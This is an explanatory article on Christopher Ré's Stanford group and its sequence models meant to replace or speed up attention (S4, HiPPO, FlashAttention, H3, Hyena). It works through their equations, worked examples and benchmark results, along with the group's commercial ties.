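# Christopher Ré's research on alternatives to attention: S4, H3, Hyena and their successors

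## Why Ré's group looked for an alternative to attention

Christopher Ré is a computer scientist at Stanford University who leads Hazy Research, a group that works on machine learning and the computer systems that run it. He came to machine learning from database research. Since about 2020, he and his students have designed sequence models to replace attention, the central operation of most large language models. Sequence models process long strings of data such as text, sound or DNA. The group's best-known models are S4, H3, Hyena, Monarch Mixer and Based. Two of his former students, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, continued this line of research and developed Mamba.

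### Attention and its cost

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of a word. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. It generates text by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Most large language models are Transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A Transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. One part of each layer processes each token separately, and another part, attention, carries information between tokens.

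For attention, the model computes three more vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token up to that point by taking their dot product, a number that is large when two vectors point the same way. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. For token i, with vectors of length d:

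output(i) = Σ w(i,j) · v(j), summed over all j ≤ i, where w(i,j) is proportional to exp(q(i)·k(j) / √d)

Suppose a document introduces a Dr Okafor on page 1 and breaks off after "Dr" on page 40. A trained Transformer can match the last "Dr" to the earlier mention and retrieve the surname, however many pages separate them.

Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the sequence length. *From Deep to Long Learning?*, a post by Dan Fu, Michael Poli and Ré (Hazy Research, 2023), gives the standard example, in which doubling the length from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens quadruples the work. Their models rely on the fast Fourier transform (FFT), an algorithm whose work grows as N log N for N tokens. The same doubling multiplies the FFT's work by 2 × log(64,000) / log(32,000), or about 2.1.

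| Tokens (N) | N² | Growth | N log₂ N | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 1.02 billion | 1 | 0.48 million | 1 |
| 64,000 | 4.10 billion | 4 | 1.02 million | 2.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 billion | 977 | 19.9 million | 42 |

Only the growth columns are safe to compare. One step of an FFT can take longer on a real chip than one step of attention, and the compute for the parts of a Transformer that handle each token separately grows only in proportion to N. Hazy Research reported that Hyena was slightly slower than a Transformer of the same size at 2,000 tokens and much faster only on longer inputs. A sub-quadratic method, whose compute grows more slowly than N², becomes faster than attention beyond some length, and much of the argument about these models is about what that length is.

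The second problem with attention is the memory it takes to generate text. To produce each new token, the model uses the keys and values of all the earlier ones, which it stores in a key-value cache rather than recomputing them at every step. For example, a model with 32 layers might store a key and a value per token in each layer, each made up of 4,096 two-byte numbers. Its cache would take up about half a megabyte per token, or 17 gigabytes at 32,000 tokens and 34 at 64,000. Many newer models shrink the cache by sharing keys and values within a layer, but it still grows with every token. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024), which Ré co-wrote, identifies this cache as the bottleneck when attention models generate text.

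To judge whether a model that needs less computation performs as well, researchers usually start with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, average the negative logarithms and raise e to that average. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. S4, the group's first widely noticed model, had a perplexity on language up to five points worse than that of Transformers. Hazy Research equated that with the gap between a model of 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one of 6.7 billion. Because perplexity is an average, a model can also score well and still fail at something that comes up only occasionally, such as finding Dr Okafor's name.

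### Ré's case for another architecture

The group argued early on that existing models could not process long enough inputs. On the Stanford AI Lab's blog, Tri Dao, Dan Fu and Karan Goel wrote that even the best models had to split long documents into chunks of a few hundred words, and that vision models worked at resolutions 10 to 100 times lower than an ordinary phone photograph. They added that audio, video and sensor readings naturally form sequences of millions of steps. They hoped that a model might learn a whole new skill from an instruction manual placed in its input, but acknowledged that nobody knew whether longer inputs would bring such abilities.

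In a March 2023 post, Fu, Poli and Ré set a more ambitious goal of contexts of millions of tokens, perhaps even a billion. They imagined a model that could summarise the plot of an entire book, or write code after reading all the code its user had ever written. They also hoped to use long contexts for high-resolution images and new kinds of data. The post's language experiments tested only whether the new models could predict ordinary text as well as Transformers do. Such performance is necessary for the larger goals, but it does not show that a model can make good use of a million tokens.

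Ré's own interest was partly philosophical. A few days earlier, in *Is AI Rare or Everywhere?*, Ré (2023) had asked which parts of the recipe for modern AI are necessary, and specifically, "Do we need transformers?" He mentioned their quadratic running time and "heuristic underpinning" as limitations, but he was more interested in whether a different path existed at all, and whether it could build on an established theory such as signal processing, so that AI researchers could borrow results from older fields. He wrote that "the answer seems to be yes", and cited Hyena as evidence. If he was right, researchers could look for alternatives to the Transformer that use less energy or learn from less data.

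That "yes" was based on small models. The Hyena language models in the March 2023 post had at most 355 million parameters and were trained on at most 15 billion tokens, while Llama, a Transformer from the same period that Ré cited, had 7 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. Ré was more guarded by December, when he spoke at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. In the abstract of his talk, *Systems for Foundation Models, and Foundation Models for Systems*, he asked whether any architecture is more efficient than the Transformer and answered "Maybe!" He promised to cover the new models' "fundamental limitations" as well as their successes. That same month, his students Arora, Zhang and Eyuboglu reported in *Zoology (Blogpost 0)* (2023) that Hyena, H3 and similar models did much worse than Transformers at recalling information from earlier in a text, and they doubted how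 well these models would replace Transformers at larger scales.

Long inputs did find a use outside language. In *An Unserious Person's Take on Axiomatic Knowledge*, Ré (2024) recalled that after the group "had something that could finally do long context", it looked for an important long sequence that most people had heard of, and chose DNA. Eric Nguyen and Poli trained HyenaDNA, which led to Evo, a genome model built with the Arc Institute that appeared on the cover of *Science* in November 2024. DNA suited the argument for long context better than text did, because a genome is a single, very long sequence.

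### FlashAttention, the group's other answer

While some of Ré's students were trying to remove attention, others were making it faster. Dao and Fu developed FlashAttention in 2022 with Stefano Ermon, Atri Rudra and Ré. It computes exact attention but runs faster because it moves less data. Ré credits the idea to database researchers, who have worried since the 1980s about the overhead of reading and writing memory.

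A graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs most AI models, has a large main memory and a much smaller, much faster memory on the chip. For 32,000 tokens, the full table of attention scores has about a billion entries, or two gigabytes at two bytes each, and a model produces many such tables. Standard attention writes each table to main memory, reads it back to apply the softmax, writes the resulting weights back, and reads them again to combine the values. The processor spends much of that time waiting for data.

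FlashAttention cuts the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit in the chip's own memory. For each block of queries, the program goes through the keys and values block by block, computes the scores and adds the weighted values to a running total. The softmax divides by a sum over all the scores, which is unknown until the last block, so the program keeps a running sum and the largest score so far, and rescales its total whenever a larger score turns up. The result matches ordinary attention up to rounding, and the program never stores the full table of scores. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, this cuts running time by a factor of two to four and memory use by a factor of 10 to 20. The number of comparisons stays the same, so doubling the sequence length still quadruples the work.

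All this weakened the case for replacing attention. A new architecture now had to beat a Transformer running up to four times as fast as before, so it needed longer inputs to gain an advantage. Transformers had also gained some of what the group had hoped to get from new architectures. Hazy Research credited FlashAttention with showing that contexts of 32,000 tokens were possible, and noted that GPT-4 could take in almost 50 pages of text.

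Ré treated the two projects as compatible. He discussed them together and promised to continue both in *How Foundation Models Changed our Work*, a post of November 2022, and again a year later in *Some Building Blocks for Foundation Model Systems* (Re, 2023). The group replied to the objection in several texts. One reply is that a fourfold speed-up is small when going from 32,000 tokens to a million multiplies attention's computation by nearly 1,000. Another comes from Path-X, a test in which a model receives an image as a string of up to 16,000 pixels and must tell whether a path in it is connected. A Transformer using FlashAttention scored 62 or 63 percent, the first Transformer to beat the 50 percent expected from guessing, while S4 scored 96 percent. On that task, at least, being able to process such long inputs was not enough to match S4. But Path-X is an artificial puzzle, and S4's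 lead there did not carry over to language.

The group's strongest reply is that FlashAttention does not shrink the key-value cache, which takes up memory for every user a model serves at once, even when no single text is very long. A model with a fixed-size memory doesn't need this cache, but it can't retrieve everything in the text it has processed.

### From architecture to local models and GPU code

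Simran Arora, the lead author of the Based work, restated the group's case in March 2025. In *BASED ✌️*, Arora (2025) called today's Transformers "way too inefficient" but also said there is "no free lunch", because a model that can recall more from its input needs more memory while running. The uses she proposed were more modest than those of 2023 and no longer included books and billion-token contexts. She suggested models for phones and laptops that need no key-value cache, small fast models that draft text for a larger one to check, and bulk processing of millions of documents.

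By then, Ré's own posts had turned to other subjects. Nearly everything after that month in Hazy Research's list of posts concerns GPU code or running models on local devices. His essay "The Great American AI Race" came out in the same month as Arora's piece. When he announced it on Hazy Research's X account, he didn't discuss architecture but called for a joint effort by universities, industry and the US government, and described himself as a "mega bull on the US and open source AI".

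Efficiency is still the theme, but Ré and his students now measure it differently. In *Intelligence Per Watt* (2025), Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, including Ré, divide a model's accuracy by the power it draws. They found that this ratio had improved 5.3 times in two years for models that run on local hardware, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7. They attribute the improvement in models to architecture, two stages of training, and distillation (teaching a small model from a large one), but leave separating these four effects to future work. The comparison runs from Mixtral-8x7B to gpt-oss-120b, both Transformers, so large gains in efficiency were available without giving up attention.

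Two of the same authors, Saad-Falcon and Narayan (May 2026), argue in *From Minions to OpenJarvis* that local devices need their own architecture, because they have plenty of memory but move data through it roughly ten times more slowly than data-centre chips. A smaller cache would reduce the amount of data to move. But Saad-Falcon and Narayan ask for dense models with few active parameters, compressed weights and training with local use in mind, and do not mention replacing attention.

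In *Retire the Abstractions*, Sul and Ré (2026) expect coding agents to make the group's own tools for writing GPU programs obsolete. They don't discuss attention, but part of its lead comes from years of hand-tuned code, including FlashAttention. If agents can soon write equally fast code for an unfamiliar design, that lead should shrink.

### Safety, access and commercial interests

Ré's main reasons for seeking an alternative to attention are cost, capability and access, along with a good deal of curiosity. He also connected architecture to safety in *Is AI Rare or Everywhere?*, in a short passage that he called crude. He suggested that if there are many ways to build a capable model, AI may be dangerous in the way gunpowder is, and regulating it like nuclear weapons, by restricting a key ingredient such as plutonium, may not work. He added that large companies may be wrong to "raise the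 drawbridges" around their models. A second architecture gives this argument little support, because Hyena needs the same chips and the same kind of training data as a Transformer, so a regulator who controlled the supply of chips would constrain both. The argument would be stronger if a new architecture made training drastically cheaper. Ré did not claim that a model without attention would be easier to understand or control.

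He also has money at stake. The biography for his 2023 talk at SLAC names him as a co-founder of Snorkel, SambaNova, Together and the venture firm Factory. Together AI's *Our team* page lists him as a founder alongside Dao. Contrary Research also lists him as a founder of Cartesia, started in September 2023, along with Goel, Gu, Arjun Desai and Brandon Yang. Cartesia sells voice models built on state-space models, the family S4 belongs to, so it gains directly if such models succeed.

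Together AI's position is more mixed. It released StripedHyena, a descendant of Hyena, but its chief scientist is Dao, whose FlashAttention helped keep Transformers competitive. *Intelligence Per Watt* also has ties to companies. It tested SambaNova hardware, among others, and acknowledges support or computing time from SambaNova, Snorkel and Together AI.

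## S4: a state-space model for long sequences

Scientists and engineers in fields from control theory to neuroscience use state-space models to describe systems that change over time. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) turned these models into a neural-network layer called S4. S4 replaces a Transformer's growing key-value cache with a state, a list of numbers whose length stays fixed as the input grows.

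### Two ways to run the same model

An S4 layer starts from two equations:

x′(t) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

Here u is the input, y the output and x the state, which holds N numbers. The matrix A determines how the state changes by itself, B how the input affects the state, and C how the layer computes the output from the state. *The Annotated S4* (Rush and Karamcheti, 2022) gives the example of a weight on a spring. The input is the force on the weight, the state holds its position and velocity, and the output is the position. The entries of A come from the weight's mass, the spring's stiffness and the friction. In a neural network, training sets the matrices instead.

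Text and digital sound come in separate steps, so S4 treats them as samples of a continuous signal, taken at intervals of Δ. A standard approximation, the bilinear method, converts the equations:

x(k) = Ā x(k−1) + B̄ u(k), y(k) = C x(k)

where Ā = (I − Δ/2·A)⁻¹(I + Δ/2·A) and B̄ = (I − Δ/2·A)⁻¹ΔB

Training adjusts Δ as well. With a small Δ, the state changes little at each step and so retains information for longer.

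Suppose the state is a single number, with Ā = 0.5 and B̄ = C = 1 (in the continuous equations, A = −2/3 and B = 4/3, with Δ = 1). The inputs are 1, 0 and 2. The state starts at zero and becomes 1, then 0.5 × 1 + 0 = 0.5, then 0.5 × 0.5 + 2 = 2.25. Because C is 1, the outputs are also 1, 0.5 and 2.25. Running the model this way, as a recurrence, suits text generation because each new token takes the same amount of work and needs only the latest state.

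The recurrence is slow to train, since a GPU has to take 16,000 steps one after another. But in training the whole input is known in advance, which allows a second method. In the example, an input contributes fully to the current output, half as much to the next and a quarter to the one after. These weights, (1, 0.5, 0.25), are the convolution kernel. In general the kernel is

K = (CB̄, CĀB̄, CĀ²B̄, …)

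The third output is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25, as before, and the GPU can compute all the outputs at once. The method requires the same Ā, B̄ and C at every step, a restriction that Mamba later dropped.

Computing a convolution over L steps directly takes about L² multiplications. Gupta, Gu and Berant (2022) explain a faster method in terms of polynomials in *Diagonal State Spaces are as Effective as Structured State Spaces*. For example, the kernel (1, 0.5, 0.25) becomes 1 + 0.5z + 0.25z², and the input (1, 0, 2) becomes 1 + 2z². The first three coefficients of their product, 1, 0.5 and 2.25, are the convolution's outputs. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) is used to evaluate both polynomials at about 2L points, and the values are multiplied point by point. An inverse FFT then converts the results back to coefficients. The whole process takes about L log L operations.

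### HiPPO: a state that summarises the past

With Ā = 0.5, an input's contribution falls below a millionth of its original size after 20 steps, while with Ā above 1 it grows without limit. Similarly, in a state-space model with a random A, both the memory and the gradients used to train it tend to shrink or grow exponentially.

Gu, Dao and colleagues (2020), in *HiPPO*, had already worked out a better choice. A fixed-size state cannot store the whole input, so they looked for the N numbers that summarise it best. Their method fits a polynomial of degree below N to the history and stores its coefficients. The first coefficient gives the average level, the second the overall slope, and later ones add finer detail. When a new input arrives, the best fit changes, and they proved that the coefficients then follow an equation of the state-space form. The model can therefore update its summary without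 going back to earlier inputs. For N = 3, the matrix that S4 uses is

```
      −1      0      0
A =  −√3     −2      0
     −√5    −√15    −3
```

The original method gives equal weight to the whole history, so its updates must shrink as the history grows. S4 needs a fixed update for its kernel, so it uses the same matrix without shrinking the updates. According to *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models* (Gu, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), the resulting fit gives older inputs exponentially less weight. Δ determines how far back the memory reaches.

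The group tested the HiPPO matrix on sequential MNIST, in which a model receives an image of a handwritten digit one pixel at a time and must name the digit. Replacing a random matrix A with the HiPPO matrix raised accuracy from 60 to 98 percent.

### Computing the kernel

The model in that test, the Linear State Space Layer, required too much computation for wider use. Computing its kernel means multiplying by Ā repeatedly, which takes about N²L operations. With the 64-number state and 16,384 steps that S4 later used on its hardest test, that is about 67 million operations for each feature in each layer. The S4 model for that test had six layers of 256 features, and training changes A, so the program must recompute every kernel at every training step.

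If A were diagonal, with zeros off the main diagonal, the program could compute its powers quickly by raising each diagonal entry to the power separately. A change of coordinates can make most matrices diagonal without changing the model's outputs. For the HiPPO matrix, though, the entries of the matrix that makes this change reach about 2^(4N/3), or 5 × 10²⁵ when N is 64. Because 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven digits, rounding errors would make the answer useless.

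S4 gets around this in four steps. The first is to split A into a well-behaved matrix and a simple correction. Take the vector P with entries √(n + ½), counting n from 0, and add the matrix PPᵀ to A:

```
            −1/2     √3/2     √5/2
A + PPᵀ =  −√3/2     −1/2    √15/2
           −√5/2   −√15/2     −1/2
```

Every entry below the diagonal is now the negative of its mirror image above. Such a matrix is "normal", which means that a rotation (in complex numbers) can make it diagonal, and rotations do not magnify rounding errors. In the new coordinates, A equals Λ − PQ*, where Λ is diagonal and PQ* is a "low-rank" matrix built from two vectors.

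Powers of Λ − PQ* are still expensive, but its inverse is not. The second step therefore replaces powers with inverses, using a generating function, the polynomial K(0) + K(1)z + K(2)z² + … whose coefficients are the kernel's entries. S4 evaluates it at L points spaced evenly around the unit circle in the complex plane, and an inverse FFT then recovers the entries. The polynomial is a geometric series, so it has a short formula. In the one-number example,

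1 + 0.5z + 0.25z² = (1 − 0.125z³) / (1 − 0.5z)

At these three points z³ = 1, so the numerator is 0.875. With matrices, the formula becomes C̃(I − Āz)⁻¹B̄, where C̃ is an adjusted version of C that the model can learn directly. This requires one matrix inverse at each point instead of a long chain of powers of Ā.

Third, S4 applies the Woodbury identity, a standard formula for the inverse of a matrix after a low-rank change:

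(D + PQ*)⁻¹ = D⁻¹ − D⁻¹P (1 + Q*D⁻¹P)⁻¹ Q*D⁻¹

D is diagonal here, so inverting it takes only N divisions, and the expression in brackets is a single number.

The remaining work at each point is to compute four sums of fractions of the form a(n) / (ω − λ(n)), where the λ(n) are the diagonal entries of Λ and ω depends on the point. Sums of this form are known as a Cauchy kernel, and numerical analysts have long had fast and stable methods for computing them. These methods reduce the number of operations from about N²L to about N + L, ignoring logarithmic factors.

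The code released with S4 did not reach that figure, because nobody had written the fast Cauchy methods for GPUs. It used a direct method that takes about NL operations. In a benchmark with 512 features, it still cut the time for one training pass through a layer from 140.7 milliseconds to 4.75, and the memory from 13,140 megabytes to 33.5.

A complete S4 layer runs a separate state-space model for each feature, then mixes the features and applies a non-linear function.

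### Results on images, sound and text

Google researchers introduced Long Range Arena in 2020 to compare models on long inputs. It has six classification tasks:

- ListOps: work out the value of a nested expression made of operations such as "maximum" and "median".
- Text: judge whether a film review is positive, reading it character by character.
- Retrieval: judge how similar two documents are, again by character.
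- Image: classify a small photograph supplied as a string of pixels.
- Pathfinder: the same connected-path puzzle as Path-X, on images of 32 × 32 pixels.
- Path-X: the full-length puzzle, on images of 128 × 128 pixels, or 16,384 steps.

S4 averaged 86.09 percent, while the best of the Transformer variants in the S4 paper's table averaged 59.37 percent. On Path-X, S4 scored 96.35 percent, while all of those variants did no better than guessing. Gupta and colleagues list a stronger Transformer variant with an average of 61.41 percent, but it too failed on Path-X.

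The first version of the S4 paper reported an average of 80.48 and a Path-X score of 88.10, and the paper's running text still gives these older results. The same model later gained more than five points from changes to training settings that the paper describes as minor, so tuning matters a good deal on this benchmark. The older Transformer scores also had room to improve. In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) reran an ordinary Transformer and got 81.6 percent on Retrieval, against 57.46 in the original comparison. The choice of tasks is less of a worry. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) shows that the ranking of Transformer variants changes with the tasks included, but S4 beat the variants in the S4 paper's table on all six tasks.

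S4 also told ten spoken words apart with 98.3 percent accuracy, working from raw recordings of 16,000 samples each. A convolutional network designed for raw audio scored 96.25 percent with almost 90 times as many parameters. When the researchers halved the sampling rate, they only had to change Δ rather than retrain the model, and S4 still scored 96.3 percent.

On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, S4 had a perplexity of 20.95, slightly worse than the 20.51 of a Transformer of about the same size. S4 needed a context of 8,192 tokens to reach that score, and an earlier version with 1,024 tokens had a perplexity of 21.28. S4 generated text 60 times faster than the Transformer, at 48,000 tokens per second against 800. In that speed test, each model processed as many texts at once as one GPU's memory could hold, which favours a model with a small state. Later tests on text showed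 wider gaps in quality and led the group to develop H3.

### Which parts of S4 mattered

Gu, Goel and Ré tested the parts of their design separately, on small photographs supplied as pixels and with models of at most 100,000 parameters. When they let training adjust A, every starting matrix led to perfect accuracy on the training images. On new images, accuracy varied by more than 15 points, with the HiPPO matrix doing best. Random matrices in the normal-plus-low-rank form did poorly. The benefit therefore came from starting with HiPPO, and the algebra only made HiPPO practical to compute.

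Gupta, Gu and Berant found that the algebra for handling the low-rank correction was unnecessary. They deleted the correction and kept only Λ, the diagonal part of the HiPPO matrix. Their model averaged 81.88 percent on Long Range Arena, compared with 80.21 percent for S4 when they ran it with its original settings. Much of the difference came from the Text task, where they had used a higher learning rate for Δ, so the result is closer to a tie than a win for their model.

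In a follow-up paper on diagonal models, Gu and colleagues proved that a diagonal version of the HiPPO matrix, made by deleting part of the original, produces the same kernel as the full matrix as the state grows. Their diagonal model, S4D, averaged 85 percent on the Long Range Arena benchmark. Its kernel can be computed in two lines of code, although in theory this requires as much computation as S4's.

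The starting values still matter, since random diagonal matrices perform much worse. *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (2025) describes one of the simplest good choices, which sets the diagonal entries to −½ + iπn for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The real part makes each component of the kernel decay and the imaginary part makes it oscillate, so the model starts with decaying waves of different frequencies. The oscillation appears to be essential for the longest inputs. *Complex-Valued Phase-Coherent Transformer* (2026) lists Path-X scores of about 92 and 93 percent for two complex-valued versions of S4D, while the real-valued version fails the task.

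### How much Long Range Arena shows

Path-X was the most striking evidence that S4 could do something Transformers could not. The posts by the Stanford AI Lab and Hazy Research slightly overstate the score of the Transformer with FlashAttention, which was 61.4 percent in the original paper. They also attribute the result to the longer input alone, but the researchers had pretrained the model on smaller images of the same kind. The paper's 63.1 percent is the score of a version of FlashAttention that skips some of the comparisons, on Path-256, a task with larger images but relatively shorter paths.

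*Never Train from Scratch* (Amos, Berant and Gupta, 2023) posed a much stronger challenge. Researchers normally trained models for Long Range Arena from random starting values, although almost nobody trains a language model for a specific task that way. Amos and his co-authors first trained a Transformer to fill in hidden parts of each task's own inputs, with no outside data, and only then trained it on the task. They also used larger models than those in the original comparison and a newer way of encoding each token's position.

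| Task | Steps | Original Transformer | Larger Transformer, from scratch | Larger Transformer, pretrained | S4, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 2,000 | 36.37 | 47.90 | 61.49 | 59.60 |
| Text | 2,048 | 64.27 | 79.08 | 91.02 | 86.82 |
| Retrieval | 4,000 | 57.46 | 82.31 | 91.57 | 90.90 |
| Image | 1,024 | 42.44 | 75.04 | 86.04 | 88.65 |
| Pathfinder | 1,024 | 71.40 | 76.64 | 94.16 | 94.20 |
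| Path-X | 16,384 | guessing | 84.72 | 92.98 | 96.35 |
| Average | | 53.66 | 74.28 | 86.21 | 86.09 |

S4's lead of 32 points shrinks to 12 with the larger, more modern Transformer, and pretraining removes the rest. Pretraining takes extra computation, but Amos and colleagues found large gains even when models trained with and without it used the same total amount. After pretraining, a much simpler diagonal model without the HiPPO starting values could also match S4, so HiPPO seems to give a model in advance what it could otherwise learn from the data.

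S4 still needs fewer computing resources than the Transformer. On Path-X, full attention was too computationally demanding for the Transformer, so each block of 4,096 pixels attended only to itself and its neighbours. At 65,536 pixels, the Transformer was too demanding to run at all. S4 could process those images, and pretraining raised its score on them from 67.82 to 87.11 percent.

Researchers still use the benchmark, and S4 remains hard to beat on its longest task, Path-X. The new models in *WaveSSM* (2026) do better than S4 on four of the six tasks, but none of them can run Path-X. Models whose parameters change with the input have particular trouble with the image tasks. In *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025), which leaves out Path-X, S4 averages 84.0 percent and Mamba 66.4. Another input-dependent model, S7, slightly beats S4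 on ListOps, Text and Retrieval but trails it by almost 30 points on each of the two image tasks. It scores 61.5 percent on Path-X, which *S7* (2024) attributes to the model forgetting details of the image that it needs later. What S4 forgets does not depend on the input, which helps when any pixel may matter.

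## H3, Hyena and Monarch Mixer: gated convolutions for language

S4 did well on sound and images but trailed Transformers on text. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues tested state-space models (SSMs) on two small tasks in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), then designed a layer called H3 that could do both. The group followed it with Hyena and Monarch Mixer in 2023. All three combine long convolutions with gating, which multiplies two signals element by element so that one controls how much of the other passes through.

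### What earlier state-space models lacked

In the first test, associative recall, a model reads pairs of keys and values, then one of the keys again, and must give that key's value. After "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the answer is 2. In the second, the induction head test, a special token appears once among random tokens and again at the end. The model must give the token that followed it the first time.

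Attention handles both tests easily because it can compare the last token with every earlier one and copy the answer. An S4 layer weights each earlier input only by its distance. The answer is seven steps back in the example but might be three steps back in another string, and S4 uses the same kernel for both. Fu and colleagues concluded that SSMs lacked the ability to store the token that follows a particular event and to compare tokens across the sequence.

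The table shows results for two-layer models on the tests and for larger models (about 125 million parameters) on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. GSS (Gated State Spaces) is an earlier SSM designed for language.

| Model | Induction head (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity on text | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | | |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | |
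| GSS | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | |

### How H3 recalls a value

H3 computes three signals from each token, Q, K and V, named after attention's queries, keys and values. It combines them as follows, where ⊙ stands for gating:

output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

The shift SSM's state holds the last few inputs and moves each along one place at every step. In the simplest case, it outputs each input one step late. The diagonal SSM is an S4D layer, which can retain information across the whole sequence. In this example, it keeps a running total.

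Suppose one part of the layer, called a head, handles the key "a". Its K and Q are 1 when the token is "a" and 0 otherwise. Its V is the digit itself when the token is a digit and 0 when the token is a letter.

| Token | a | 2 | c | 4 | b | 3 | d | 1 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| K after the shift | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
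| Shifted K × V | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Running total | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first gate opens only for the token right after an "a", so the 2 enters the running total and the other digits do not. The second gate opens only when the current token is "a", so the 2 comes out at the end.

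Fu and colleagues prove that an H3 layer can solve associative recall for four keys and four values, using a separate head for each key, which attention does not need. They write the values in binary, so if a pair occurs twice, the total is a multiple of the right code and a later step can still decode it. Since a language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, the proof is weak evidence about recall in ordinary text, which the group measured a year later.

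### H3's results on text

On OpenWebText, H3's perplexity was 0.4 worse than the Transformer's, while S4D's was 4.3 worse. The small tests were only a rough guide to performance on text, since GSS did worse than S4D on both of them but better on OpenWebText.

The researchers also built a hybrid model with two attention layers and ten H3 layers, which beat the Transformer by one point. GSS without attention was 3 points behind H3, but with two attention layers it came within 0.2 of the H3 hybrid. H3's design therefore seems to matter much less once a model has a little attention.

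Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. The largest had a perplexity of 5.4 (lower is better), against 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a Transformer of the same size. Other researchers had trained GPT-Neo, so differences in training may explain some of the gap. In a fairer comparison, the group trained both a hybrid and a Transformer, each with 125 million parameters. The hybrid's perplexity was lower by 0.9 after 5 billion tokens and by 0.5 after 15 billion (10.2 against 10.7).

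H3 without attention did much worse on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, than the small difference in perplexity suggested. With no worked examples in the prompt, a model of 125 million parameters averaged 40.4 percent, compared with 50.8 for GPT-Neo and 53.9 for the hybrid. On ReCoRD, which asks which name from a news article fills a gap in a sentence, it scored 15.8 percent and the hybrid scored 55.0.

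The hybrid's attention layers still scale quadratically with sequence length and need a key-value cache. But only two of the 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid's 24 layers use attention, so its cache is much smaller than a Transformer's. With prompts of 1,536 tokens, it generated 1,240 tokens per second, compared with 520 for a Transformer of similar size.

To train these models, the group also had to speed up the fast Fourier transform (FFT). An A100 GPU can do about 312 trillion operations per second in its matrix-multiplication units, which a standard FFT doesn't use, but only about 20 trillion outside them. The group's program, FlashConv, splits the FFT into small matrix multiplications and, like FlashAttention, keeps intermediate results in the chip's fast memory. Sequences longer than about 8,000 tokens don't fit there, so FlashConv processes them in chunks and passes the SSM's state from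 one chunk to the next. This gives mathematically the same result as one large FFT. FlashConv doubled S4's speed on Long Range Arena.

### Hyena: longer chains and freer kernels

"These last few attention layers have been bothering us," Poli, Massaroli and colleagues wrote when they announced Hyena in March 2023. They wanted to know whether language models need any operation that compares all pairs of tokens. In the paper, *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), they generalise H3 to a chain of any length:

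z(1) = v

z(n+1) = x(n) · (h(n) ∗ z(n)), for n = 1, …, N

Here v and the x(n) are signals computed from the input, h(n) is a convolution kernel, ∗ is convolution and · is gating. The output is z(N+1), and N is the order. Each step convolves the signal and then gates it, which takes about L log L operations for L tokens.

H3 is the case N = 2. Put K in the place of v, V in the place of x(1) and Q in the place of x(2), and the chain becomes

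output = Q · (h(2) ∗ (V · (h(1) ∗ K)))

In the recall example, h(1) is (0, 1, 0, 0, …), which delays the signal by one step, and h(2) is (1, 1, 1, …), which produces a running sum. Hyena's language models also mostly use order 2, so they differ from H3 mainly in how they produce their kernels.

H3 takes its kernels from SSMs, which limits the shapes they can have. In Hyena, a small neural network computes the kernel's weight h(t) from the position t. The network contains sine functions, so the weights can change sharply from one position to the next. The layer then multiplies the weights by a window that fades with distance at a different rate for each feature. The number of parameters doesn't depend on the kernel's length. Hyena also applies a three-token convolution when it computes v and the x(n), which lets it compare neighbouring tokens.

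These choices made a large difference to associative recall. Poli and his co-authors tested two-layer models on strings of 131,000 tokens, and Hyena scored 97.2 percent while H3 scored 0.6 percent. When they put kernels from CKConv, an earlier method that also uses a neural network, into the same order-2 design, the score was 14.3 percent. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from the fading window and short convolutions, rather than from the neural network alone.

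This test was easier than its length suggests because the strings used only 30 different symbols. Each pair came up thousands of times, so a model did not have to retrieve something it had seen only once, 100,000 tokens earlier. The comparison with attention was also uneven. At 64,000 tokens, Hyena scored 100 percent and a Transformer with FlashAttention scored 26.7 percent, but each model had only 2,000 training examples. Poli and colleagues say Transformers can solve the task at such lengths if they have enough examples and memory.

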